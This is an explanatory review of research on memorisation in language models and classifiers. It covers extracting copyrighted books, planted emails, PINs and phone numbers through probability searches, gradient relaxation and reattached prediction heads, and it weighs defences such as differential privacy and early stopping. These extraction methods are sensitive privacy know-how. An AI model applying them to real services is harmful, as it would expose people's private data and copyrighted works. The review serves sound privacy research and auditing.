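A model with a low average rate of memorisation can still have memorised a particular text almost completely. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

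*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers moved through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Those next 50 tokens counted as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. By this standard, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

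*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was an extreme exception in Llama 3.1 70B. Extractable suffixes covered about 96% of the book, and suffixes that the model had at least a 50% chance of generating covered 43%. Coverage stayed below 0.4% for the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

Larger models usually memorised more, but size alone is a poor guide. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B had 3.9% and 5.8%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those two models trained on the same copy of the book. Within the Llama family, where every model trained on Books3, newer versions typically memorised more than older ones of similar size.

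These tests supply fresh text from the book at every step, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its first few words. Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The only other text they supplied was a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter, so for nearly all of the book the model was continuing its own output.

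Production chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and their developers don't disclose the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. For the same *Harry Potter* book, they recovered these shares:

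| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Even the 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. But the book was unusual, and most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. These shares are not a ranking of how much each model memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel from July 2025, too recent to be in any of the training sets, and could not extract even its opening from any of the four models.

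Famous books are a favourable case for extraction. Quotations and copies are all over the internet, so the training data probably contained many passages more than once. The testers also had the original to compare with. A private email may occur only once, and an attacker who recovers it may not know that it is genuine.

### Predictable text and memorised text

A model can also produce a training passage because the passage was easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model correctly produced the next ten for 7.54% of the training passages. They used the newer passages to estimate a false-positive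 rate of 1.84% for the same test, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction.

With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% rate came from a single match, which turned out to be in the model's training data. Long exact matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but short ones need to be checked against a control.

In the same study, Cooper and colleagues distinguish what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book, excluding quotations of older text. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out within 100,000 attempts.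 The threshold for this book was about 10⁻²¹, and extracting a passage with that probability would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

### Planted emails and phone numbers

Most secrets are much shorter than 50 tokens, and in web data the number of copies correlates with other properties, such as how formulaic the text is. An experimenter can separate the effect of repetition from these properties by planting secrets and choosing how often each one occurs. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) did this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* with 800 email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the secrets into six groups and planted each secret 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the training data, depending on its group.

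They planted the secrets among 75,000 other examples and fine-tuned four models with between one and two billion weights. The three tasks were sorting news articles by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), and listing the personal data in a text. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run went through the data three times, so a secret with 50 copies came up 150 times.

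Each planted example gave the model the text before an email address or phone number and trained it to reply with the missing value. The attacker knew this text and could see only the model's output. An attempt succeeded if the value appeared anywhere in the reply. The table gives the share of planted values recovered by greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs. The rows marked "clipped" used gradient clipping, which limits how much any single example can change the weights in one step.

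| Model and training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, clipped | 0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
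| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| VaultGemma-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |

Guessing from context can't explain these results, because the models almost never reproduced secrets that had a single copy in the training data. With ordinary training, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced more than half of the secrets at 10 copies and Gemma-3-1B did so at 50, while VaultGemma-1B never reached half. Drawing ten random samples per secret instead of one greedy answer gave much the same curves.

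Each group contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at several levels of repetition. Recovery rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. This is good evidence that repetition itself increases recovery.

The thresholds depend on the training settings as well as the model. In separate runs with settings chosen for each model's performance on the tasks, VaultGemma reproduced 95.8% of the secrets with ten copies, and Gemma-3-1B reproduced 93.6%. Gemma-3-1B also reproduced about 30% of the secrets with only one copy, though this figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, but that guarantee covers the pretraining data and not secrets added later.

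Clipping delayed extraction in LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B but did not prevent it, and at 50 copies it made Gemma-3-1B leak more. Differentially private training also adds random noise to the clipped gradients. With a privacy budget of ε = 5, none of the 9,600 greedy attempts recovered a secret, and neither did random sampling. Tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 with 1, 10 and 50 copies also recovered none.

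The formal guarantee limits the influence of one training example. A secret with 50 copies is in 50 examples, so its protection is much weaker than ε = 5 suggests, and the guarantee alone does not explain the zeros. They are an experimental finding about these models and attacks, and a stronger attack might do better.

The noise also lowered the models' accuracy on their tasks. On MNLI, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, about the rate for guessing among three answers. Models that learned so little of their task may have learned little of anything, including the secrets. Gemma-2-2B is better evidence for private training, because in the separately tuned runs it kept an accuracy of 79.2% at ε = 5 and the attack still recovered nothing.

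### Membership scores and extraction

Noor and colleagues tested whether membership scores could identify the secrets that a model would reproduce, which would let an auditor skip the extraction attack. Using only the planted secrets, they measured how well each score separated those the model reproduced from those it did not. Across the ordinary and clipped models, the AUROC was 0.691 for the loss and 0.689 for exposure. It was 0.544, close to chance, for Window-Based Comparison, a recent membership attack based on local signs of memorisation within a text.

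In some of the separately tuned models, the same attack distinguished planted secrets from unseen ones, its intended task, with an AUROC above 0.96. The training settings differed, so this result is not fully comparable with the attack's performance at predicting extraction. Within one set of runs, the gap was smaller but in the same direction for Gemma-2-2B with ordinary training, where the attack had an AUROC of 0.738 for membership and 0.468 for predicting extraction. VaultGemma with clipping was an exception, at 0.661 for membership and 0.791 for extraction.

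A low average exposure does not rule out extraction either. In the separately tuned runs, LLaMA-3.2-1B had an average exposure of 2.5 bits, not far above the 1.5 bits of its differentially private versions, yet it reproduced 69% of the secrets that had ten copies in the training data.

These recovery rates come from a set-up that favours the attacker. The secret was the training target, so training directly taught the model to write it after the same words that the attacker later supplied. Another training task also taught the model to output personal data. A text classifier gets no such training, and neither does a language model trained to write only a label when the secret is in its input.

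## Planted-text experiments that use only the classifier's label probabilities

Elmahdy and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether a classifier's label probabilities can reveal its training text. They planted sequences of random words in the training data of a BERT classifier, then tried to recover the end of a sequence from its beginning. In their best setting, the missing last word was among the top 100 of about 17,000 candidates in nine runs out of ten. When the last two words were missing, they ranked in the top 100 in three runs, and when the last three were missing, they never did. This is good evidence that label probabilities can leak wording, but the experiment needed 100 copies of the sequence and a set of near-copies with other labels.

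### The search

An example of their canaries is "expected Disney activated Fulton rebel scalp Stark fraud myths Palestine". Its label is a subreddit, one of the topic forums on Reddit. An attacker who knows the label and the first nine words can try every word on the list in tenth place and note the probability of that label each time. The search picks the word v that makes the label y most likely:

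xₜ = argmaxᵥ P(y | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v)

The attack works if training on the full sequence raised the label's probability more for the true ending than for others. The attacker also needs that label's probability for every query, even when the classifier predicts a different label.

The classifier tends to favour words that are common in its training data, so Elmahdy and colleagues added a penalty. The score becomes P(y | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v) − λC(v), where C(v) is a normalised count of how often v occurs in the training data and λ sets the size of the penalty. If C(v) is a share of all words, a λ of 0.01 can lower a score by at most 0.01, so it only reorders words whose scores differ by less than that. An outsider would not normally have these counts but could estimate them from public text.

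When several words are missing, the search keeps a beam, a list of the k best partial sequences, and extends each of them with every possible word. The beam saves a great deal of work, as the query counts for a 17,000-word list show:

| Missing words | Queries with a beam of 100 | Queries to test every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 1,717,000 | 289 million |
| 3 | 3,417,000 | 4.9 trillion |

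At 100 queries a second, the search would take about three minutes for one word, almost five hours for two, and nine and a half hours for three. The attack is black-box in the sense that it doesn't access the model's weights. But Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024), in *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, classify a similar search as white-box because they consider the number of queries impractical against an ordinary online service.

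The beam search can discard a correct word because it scores incomplete texts, and this weakness matters more than the computation it requires. When two words are missing, the search has to choose candidates for the ninth word before it has a tenth, so it scores nine-word texts. The classifier learned the label from the complete ten-word text and wasn't trained on the nine-word version. If the true ninth word isn't in the top 100 at this stage, the search can't recover it. Generative models avoid this mismatch because they train on every prefix.

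### The experiment

Elmahdy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 subreddits each post came from. They trained for up to ten passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a separate set of 2,500 posts. Accuracy averaged 47.7% on the training posts and 42.9% on the separate set, so the classifier had not overfitted much.

They built each canary from ten random whole words in BERT's vocabulary and gave it the label of the rarest subreddit, where they expected memorisation to be easiest. The main experiment used 100 copies. They also planted the near-copies, which they call supporting canaries.

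Each experiment had ten runs. With k = 100 and λ = 0.01, the missing text was in the top k in nine runs when only the last word was missing, three when the last two words were missing, and none when the last three were missing. With no penalty, the counts were eight, two and none. This one-run difference is too small to show that the penalty helps, especially since λ = 0.01 was the best of the five values tried. Large penalties clearly hurt the search, which found the last word in only one run at λ = 10.

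For two words, Elmahdy and colleagues give a chance rate of about 1 in 30,000, the square of the one-word rate of 0.58%. That would be right if each word had its own list of 100. If the list holds 100 pairs of words, the rate is 100 in 289 million, or about 1 in 2.9 million. At either rate, three successes in ten runs would be very unlikely by chance, so they are very strong evidence that the classifier retained some of the wording, even though the search failed in the other seven runs.

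The next table shows how many of ten runs succeeded for the last word as the number of copies falls. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the top-100 success rate, calculated here with the exact binomial method.

| Copies of the canary | In the top 50 | In the top 100 | In the top 200 | 95% interval for the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 55.5–99.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 18.7–81.3% |
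| 25 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6.7–65.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3–44.5% |

Ten runs are enough to show that 100 copies leak more than ten copies, but not to distinguish 100 copies from 50. Even the complete failure on three words is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. The intervals also treat the runs as independent, but Elmahdy and colleagues do not specify whether each run used a new canary. If they reused one, the intervals understate the uncertainty about other canaries.

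With 25 copies, three successes are far more than luck would produce. The evidence is weaker with ten copies. Random guessing would give at least one top-100 success in ten runs about 6% of the time, and at least two top-200 successes about 0.6% of the time. There is probably some leakage at ten copies, but very little that an attacker could use. Elmahdy and colleagues did not test text planted only once, which is how most private messages would occur.

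### Why the search needed near-copies

At first, the search could not use the label probabilities to find the canary's ending. The first seven to nine words were enough for the classifier to give the label a high probability, and that probability was similar for every possible ending. The theory predicts this saturation problem.

A supporting canary has the same opening words as the original but a different random ending and a different label. Elmahdy and colleagues planted one in each of the other 99 subreddits. The opening then occurred 199 times, 100 of them with the rarest subreddit's label.

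If a classifier ignored the ending, the best it could now do is give that label a probability of about 50% and each of the others about 0.5%. Its loss would be about 0.69 on each copy of the original and 5.3 on each supporting canary. It has to use the ending to reduce the loss further. The change also makes the result easier for the attacker to read, because a probability near 50% is far from saturation.

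With 100 copies of the original canary and no supporting canaries, one of ten runs succeeded, whether the list had 50, 100 or 200 words. With all 99 supporting canaries and the same search (no penalty, top 100), eight of ten succeeded. Elmahdy and colleagues take the single success as a sign that extraction is possible without supporting canaries. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would put the target word in the top 50 at least once in about 3% of such ten-run experiments.

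They also tried planting the near-copy in only one other subreddit. The search then succeeded in four or five runs out of ten, whether they planted the near-copy 25, 50 or 99 times. Five successes compared with one would be weak evidence alone, but the similar results at all three levels make it likely that even one competing label helps. Elmahdy and Salem (2023) later reported in *Deconstructing Classifiers* that near-copies with different labels also greatly improved recovery in their experiment.

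In generative models too, the result for one planted text can depend heavily on what else the tester planted. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to answer banking queries with a label followed by a customer name and a secret code. Codes planted four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every code had four copies, but 13.29 bits, the maximum, when the training data also contained other codes with more copies. The model was trained to write the codes, so this experiment didn't test label probabilities.

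Real datasets could contain something like supporting canaries by accident. For example, many customer messages might begin with "my order number is" but be labelled differently, as refunds, deliveries or complaints. Those messages usually contain other words that help predict the label, though, so the classifier would rely less on the number. An attacker who can add training data could also plant the near-copies.

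### How much the planted text dominated the data

One hundred copies are about 1% of the training data, and the supporting canaries bring the planted share to nearly 2%. In a dataset of a million messages, 1% would be 10,000 copies. Elmahdy and colleagues used only one size of dataset, so we don't know whether leakage depends more on the share or on the absolute number of copies.

The canary made up a much larger share of its own class than of the whole training set. With 10,000 posts in 100 subreddits, the average subreddit has 100 posts, so the rarest has at most 100. The 100 copies of the canary were therefore at least half of that class's training examples, and resembling the canary was a large part of what defined the class for this classifier. This resembles Brown and colleagues' experiments on classes with a single training example. The result might be quite different in a popular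 subreddit, a case Elmahdy and colleagues left for future work.

### What a place in the top 100 is worth

If all three list sizes were tested on the same runs, the true word ranked in the top 50 in seven of the ten runs with 100 copies, between 51 and 100 in two, and between 101 and 200 in one. Elmahdy and colleagues do not report how often it ranked first.

A rank of 100 out of 17,000 is an exposure of 7.4 bits. For comparison, *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 1.44 bits for canaries that a model has not memorised. Identifying the exact word takes about 14 bits, so the search provides at least half of the information needed and may leave up to 6.6 bits to guess.

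That can still help an attacker who can check guesses. A similar gain would cut the 10,000 possible PINs to about 59. If the right PIN is among them, an attacker with three tries at a cash machine would have about a 5% chance of success, compared with 0.03% for blind guessing.

The attack also requires the attacker to know much of the message in advance, and people rarely know seven words of a ten-word private message without knowing the rest. A message with a standard opening is a more plausible target, but the attacker still has to know which opening to try and what label the company gave the message.

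With natural text, the highest-scoring word may also simply be the one most closely associated with the label in ordinary text, like "savings" in a banking sentence. Elmahdy and colleagues give the example of a classifier that leaks the party in "I vote for X party", a post labelled "politics". The search is easy because there are only a few plausible parties, but the highest-scoring name may just be the party most often linked with politics.

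### Use in an audit

The same rank is more useful to an auditor who planted the text, and Elmahdy and colleagues focus on this use. The auditor already knows every word of the canary and only has to show that the company trained on it. Such an audit could reveal that a company used data without authorisation or ignored a request to delete someone's data.

The audit is convincing only if it has a low false-positive rate, which is the chance that a canary would do this well if the model had never trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership tests cannot establish this rate for a large commercial model, because an outsider doesn't know what else is in the training data and can't retrain the model without the disputed text.

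Random canaries avoid the problem. Suppose the auditor draws a word at random from a list of N words, and the company never trains the model on that word. Whatever the model's scores are, at most k words can be in the top k, so the auditor's word has at most a k/N chance of being among them. With a list of 17,000 words, the chance of being in the top 100 is at most 0.59%. The auditor can calculate this limit without knowing how the company trained the model.

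Planting several canaries makes the test much stronger. If an auditor plants five with independently chosen endings and two rank in the top 100, the chance of at least two ranking that high by luck is about 1 in 2,900.

Zhang and colleagues attach two conditions to this bound. The auditor has to choose the word at random, independently of the model, and the planted text must not influence other training data, or the model could learn the word from that data instead. For example, if another Reddit user quotes the strange post in a reply, a high rank no longer proves that the company used the original. The auditor should also fix the list of words, the value of k and any penalty before looking at the results, since trying several settings and reporting the best one raises the false-positive rate.

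A high rank is therefore good evidence that the company used the text, but the test can miss text that was used. In the experiment, a top-100 test would have detected the canary in 90% of runs with 100 copies and 10% of runs with ten. An individual may struggle to supply 100 copies, and a company that removes duplicates would delete most of them. The auditor also has to get the near-copies into the data with different labels. That is feasible on Reddit, where users pick the label by choosing where to post, but much harder when the company's staff assign the labels.

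An audit also depends on what the service returns. Elmahdy and colleagues had access to label probabilities and did not test rounded probabilities or hard labels, either of which could leave thousands of candidates tied. The method only works for text that someone planted before training, so it can't help a customer who begins to wonder about old emails after the company has trained its model.

### Later work

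The experiment appeared in a short workshop paper, and Elmahdy and colleagues describe its results as preliminary. No independent group appears to have replicated it, and no one seems to have published a test of the same search on a text classifier larger than BERT-base. Elmahdy and Salem reran the search in 2023 as a baseline for a new attack, and the true word's average rank was mostly in the hundreds or thousands.

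Dentan and colleagues adapted the left-to-right search to models that pick out fields in scanned forms and receipts. The token with the lowest loss was often wrong and sometimes absurd, such as "paranoia" where a date should be. They therefore used a separate language model to shortlist plausible tokens first. Such a filter can help with real text because items like dates follow a recognizable format, but it couldn't have helped Elmahdy and colleagues find a random word. Some correct answers also come from the filter rather than the model under attack.

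Most other research differs in its methods or aims. The survey by Zhou and colleagues, which covers work up to 2026, lists only two inversion attacks on text classifiers, and both need the weights. So do the inversion attacks in *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024). In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, the tests on text use sentence embeddings and GPT-2's own completions instead of a classifier's labels. *Label Forensics* (2025) deals with an investigator who sees only hard labels and tries to work out what each one means. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, predict which examples a model will memorise but don't try to recover their text.

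The search could work better or worse on a larger classifier. Larger generative models usually memorise more, and the same could be true of classifiers. But a larger classifier might be more confident of the label after the first nine words, which would make the tenth even harder to detect.

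## Planted-text experiments that use the classifier's weights

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can use gradients to search for missing words, or rebuild the network to produce a different output. Parikh and colleagues used gradients on a small voice-command model and, in their best setting, recovered a planted four-digit PIN in half of the trials. Ordinary precautions during training stopped almost all of the leak. Elmahdy and Salem rebuilt a BERT classifier to propose missing words. They found leakage through the label scores, but the proposed words were no better than those from a public BERT model that had never seen the planted text.

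### Searching for words with gradients

Parikh and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them. The model assigns each command an intent, which is a label for the whole text, and tags individual words that carry details such as names. Its training loss is the sum of the intent loss and the tagging loss.

The attacker has the weights and knows the opening words, the intent, the tags and the number of missing tokens. Unlike in training, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the missing tokens to lower the loss, hoping that the loss is lowest for the text the model trained on.

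Words are hard to adjust because the network looks up each token's vector in a table, and gradients can't pass through a lookup. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) say this is why they select existing texts instead of generating new ones. Parikh and colleagues first tried adjusting the vectors freely and then choosing the nearest real token, which worked about as well as random guessing.

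Their successful version replaces the lookup with a weighted average. A lookup is equivalent to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. The attack relaxes this into shares that sum to one. Each missing position i has an adjustable score z for every candidate token v, and a temperature T controls how sharply the shares favour the highest score:

share(i, v) = exp(z(i, v) / T) / Σ exp(z(i, w) / T)

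The sum runs over all candidates w. The network receives the average of the candidates' vectors, weighted by their shares. The shares change smoothly, so the scores can be adjusted using gradients.

The shares also have to move towards 0% or 100%, because the result must be a single digit rather than a mixture of ten. Lowering the temperature, T, does this. If the score for 4 is 0.3 above the scores for the other nine digits, its share is 13% at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.1 and 98% at T = 0.047. Parikh and colleagues started at 0.1 and multiplied T by 0.997 at each step, which brings it to 0.047 after 250 steps. They then took the token with the largest share at each position.

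The candidates were only the ten digits or, for another type of canary, twelve colour names. An attacker with the weights could compute the loss for all 10,000 four-digit PINs. That would also have shown whether trials failed because the search missed the PIN with the lowest loss or because the true PIN did not have the lowest loss. Gradients are more useful for a ten-digit phone number, which has ten billion possible values.

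### How much the gradient search recovered

Parikh and colleagues planted three kinds of canary: "my pin code is" followed by digits, "call" followed by digits, and "color" followed by colours. Most of their results come from Snips, a dataset of voice-assistant commands. They describe ten trials per setting, each with a new random canary. The table gives the share of trials that recovered the whole missing part and, in brackets, the share of individual tokens that were correct. They tested five different numbers of planted copies, between 10 and 2,000, and each entry is the best of the five results.

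| Missing tokens | PIN | Phone number | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% (82%) | 30% (60%) | 40% (70%) |
| 6 | 10% (57%) | 20% (50%) | 30% (55%) |
| 8 | 0% (43%) | 0% (42%) | 10% (52%) |
| 10 | 10% (57%) | 0% (41%) | 0% (41%) |

Random guessing would get 10% of digits, 8% of colours and one in 10,000 four-digit PINs right. The 50% for PINs is based on five successes in ten trials, so its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 81%. It is also somewhat inflated because it is the result for the best-performing number of copies.

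Longer secrets are harder to recover partly because every token has to be right. If each digit were recovered independently, 82% accuracy per digit would give a whole four-digit PIN 45% of the time, close to the observed 50%. At 57% accuracy, a whole ten-digit PIN would be recovered only 0.4% of the time, but the attack succeeded in 10% of trials, so some canaries probably leaked much more than others. When the attack got only four of the ten digits right, an attacker would not know which four were correct.

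Parikh and colleagues also tested canaries planted only once, which Elmahdy and colleagues did not. With four tokens missing, the attack recovered the whole canary in 33% of trials for colours and 10% each for PINs and phone numbers. The 33% can't come from exactly ten trials. When all ten digits of a phone number were missing, the attack never recovered them, but it succeeded in one trial in ten when the attacker chose the three-digit area code, leaving seven digits missing.

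A single success gives a poor estimate of the true rate, but the individual digits are much stronger evidence that the model retained parts of PINs that each appeared in only one training example. For these PINs, 16 of 40 digits were right, compared with four expected from guessing. The probability of getting at least 16 right by luck is less than one in a million. Knowledge of ordinary language cannot explain the result either, because the digits were random.

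But the set-up made that easier. The planted commands had invented intents, such as "PinIntent", and an invented tag, "canary", so copies of the canary appear to have been the only examples of their label, as in the experiments by Brown and colleagues on classes with a single example. In a real assistant, many customers' commands would share the intent. The tags may also have helped, because they make the loss depend on a prediction at every missing position. The loss of a text classifier that returns one label does not include these per-position predictions, and Parikh and colleagues did not test the intent label alone.

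### An uneven effect of repetition

For four missing tokens, the share of correct tokens changed with the number of copies as follows:

| Copies | PIN | Phone number | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42% | 57% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 70% |
| 500 | 73% | 62% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 52% | 65% |

Recovery rose between one copy and ten for all three types, but beyond ten copies it kept rising only for the PIN. A difference of ten percentage points is only four tokens, so some of the variation is probably noise. Parikh and colleagues also report a general decline above 1,000 copies. In generative models, recovery usually keeps rising with repetition.

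Saturation could explain the difference, because extra copies change the model little once it predicts the intent and tags with near certainty. Parikh and colleagues did not test this and say they are unsure what makes the attack possible. They expected ATIS, a smaller dataset, to be easier to memorise, but the attack worked best on Snips. It worked worst on a third dataset, NLU-Evaluation, where they tried up to 10,000 copies.

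### Dropout, early stopping and character embeddings

The model in these experiments was trained without three common precautions: dropout, early stopping and character embeddings. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part. Early stopping ends training when the loss on separate validation data stops falling, defined here as 20 passes without improvement. Character embeddings give the network a second description of each word, computed from its spelling.

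Parikh and colleagues repeated the attack using these precautions, with 10, 500 and 1,000 copies of the canary. The table shows the share of correct tokens, averaged over the three copy counts and three types of canary.

| Training | Correct tokens |
|---|---|
| No precautions | 66% |
| Dropout | 32% |
| Character embeddings | 26% |
| Early stopping | 13% |
| Early stopping and character embeddings | 9% |
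| Dropout and early stopping | 7% |
| All three | 7% |
| Random guessing | 9% |

Every precaution, even alone, cut the recovery of whole canaries to nearly zero, and none noticeably hurt the model's performance on its task. Early stopping provided most of the protection. Dropout alone was unreliable. At 1,000 copies, the attack still got 65% of the colours right, the same share as without dropout.

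These results show that the precautions stop this attack, but not that the model no longer contains the secret. Character embeddings make the search harder. The attack moves gradually from one digit to another by mixing ten digit vectors, but a mixture has no spelling, and part of the network requires a real word as input. An attacker who submitted all 10,000 PINs would use only real words and avoid this obstacle.

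Early stopping doesn't always prevent leaks either, though the voice-command model may have leaked mostly because it trained for too long. Elmahdy and colleagues used early stopping with BERT, and their classifier still leaked the last word of a canary. In generative models, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation begins well before the validation loss starts to rise, and that neither dropout nor early stopping prevents it.

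### Putting BERT's word-prediction head back

To fill in a blank, BERT's body, or main part of the network, produces a vector at that position, and a word-prediction head turns the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Developers discard this head when they build a classifier, but anyone can download the original. Elmahdy and Salem removed the label head from a fine-tuned classifier and reattached the original word-prediction head, calling the result a "Frankenstein model".

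The attacker replaces the missing word with a blank, and the rebuilt model lists words that might fit. The attacker removes punctuation and word fragments from the list, puts each remaining word into the sentence, runs the sentence through the intact classifier and computes the loss for the known label. The word with the lowest loss is the best guess.

The new attack needs the classifier's weights only to generate its proposals. It ranks them using the label's probability, which the search by Elmahdy and colleagues also used the previous year. The attack therefore tests both the network's body and its label scores.

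Elmahdy and Salem fine-tuned BERT-base on 10,000 Yelp reviews with the five possible star ratings as labels, and separately on 10,000 posts from 100 subreddits. They planted 14 canaries, most of them five words long. Some were ordinary sentences, such as "King James is the best", and others were random words, such as "Ghent sentiments catastrophic laude flatly". In nearly all tests, the last word was missing. They describe limiting each canary to one copy, but their tables only have results for 5, 25 and 100 copies.

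As a baseline, they ranked all 22,413 whole words in the vocabulary by the classifier's loss. The table gives the true word's average rank over ten runs for six of the 14 targets, and the median of that average across all 14.

| Missing word | Reddit, 5 copies | Reddit, 25 | Reddit, 100 | Yelp, 5 copies | Yelp, 25 | Yelp, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 5,951 | 308 | 65 | 2,601 | 1,607 | 202 |
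| 1974 | 5,738 | 260 | 265 | 2,861 | 2,639 | 281 |
| best | 1,884 | 240 | 99 | 451 | 73 | 7 |
| flatly | 8,387 | 1,349 | 258 | 1,638 | 2,170 | 6,798 |
| towels | 3,394 | 2,753 | 905 | 3,390 | 5,031 | 7,137 |
| night | 908 | 1,277 | 2,107 | 1,716 | 4,937 | 4,013 |
| Median of all 14 | 3,245 | 1,133 | 407 | 2,434 | 2,033 | 2,953 |

The target "1968" comes from the canary "My social security number is 1968". On Reddit, its exposure at five copies is log₂ 22,413 − log₂ 5,951, or 1.9 bits, not far above the 1 bit of a typical word that nobody planted. At 100 copies it is 8.4 bits. An attacker guessing in rank order would need about 65 tries instead of several thousand. (One very bad run can spoil an average rank, so the average exposure may be higher than these figures.)

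The change in a word's rank as copies are added is better evidence than any single rank. Elmahdy and Salem chose the words themselves and did not report ranks from a classifier that had never trained on them. "Best" ranks seventh on Yelp, but it might rank highly for a five-star label in any review classifier. *Truth Serum* addresses this problem by comparing a model with others trained without the secret. In its language-model experiments, ranking candidates by the target model's loss alone gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits. But a word's ordinary association with a label can't explain a climb from rank 5,951 to 65 as the number of copies grows. On Reddit, 12 of the 14 words ranked better at 100 copies than at five.

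On Yelp, only seven of the 14 improved, and the other seven got worse. "Towels" fell from 3,390 to 7,137 and "flatly" from 1,638 to 6,798. Plausibly, the opening words again determine the label, and more copies strengthen that link. The number of labels may matter too. With 100 subreddits, 100 copies can make up half or more of a small class, whereas the average Yelp rating has about 2,000 reviews. Elmahdy and Salem do not explain why the results differ, but the difference makes repetition alone a poor predictor of leakage from a classifier.

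### What untouched BERT proposes

If the fine-tuned body has retained the planted word and the restored head can recover it, the head's predictions would show memorisation. But the head might also predict a sensible word because of BERT's pretraining on English. To control for this, Elmahdy and Salem use the public BERT model, without fine-tuning, to predict words for the same blanks.

Their tables allow a direct comparison of how far down each model's list the true word appears. At 100 copies, the restored head placed it higher than public BERT did in 11 of 28 cases (14 words on two datasets) and lower in 17. More copies didn't help either. Between five and 100 copies, the restored head's placement improved in 15 cases and worsened in 13, about what coin tosses would produce. The individual results for 100 copies on Reddit show the pattern:

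| Missing word | Place in public BERT's list | Place in the restored head's list |
|---|---|---|
| move | 10 | 1,153 |
| best | 128 | 1,986 |
| towels | 3,066 | 8,114 |
| 1968 | 7,156 | 3,200 |
| flatly | 11,128 | 7,111 |
| internship | 25,646 | 15,999 |

Fine-tuning made the head worse at predicting words that fit naturally, such as "move" in "Love makes the chest move". It often improved the rank of words that public BERT had ranked as very unlikely, such as "internship" at the end of a random string. We would expect both changes if the language model had become less accurate, because noise pulls very high and very low ranks towards the middle. The improvement for "1968" could be memorisation, but on Reddit the restored head already ranked it 3,810th with five copies, so the other 95 copies made little difference.

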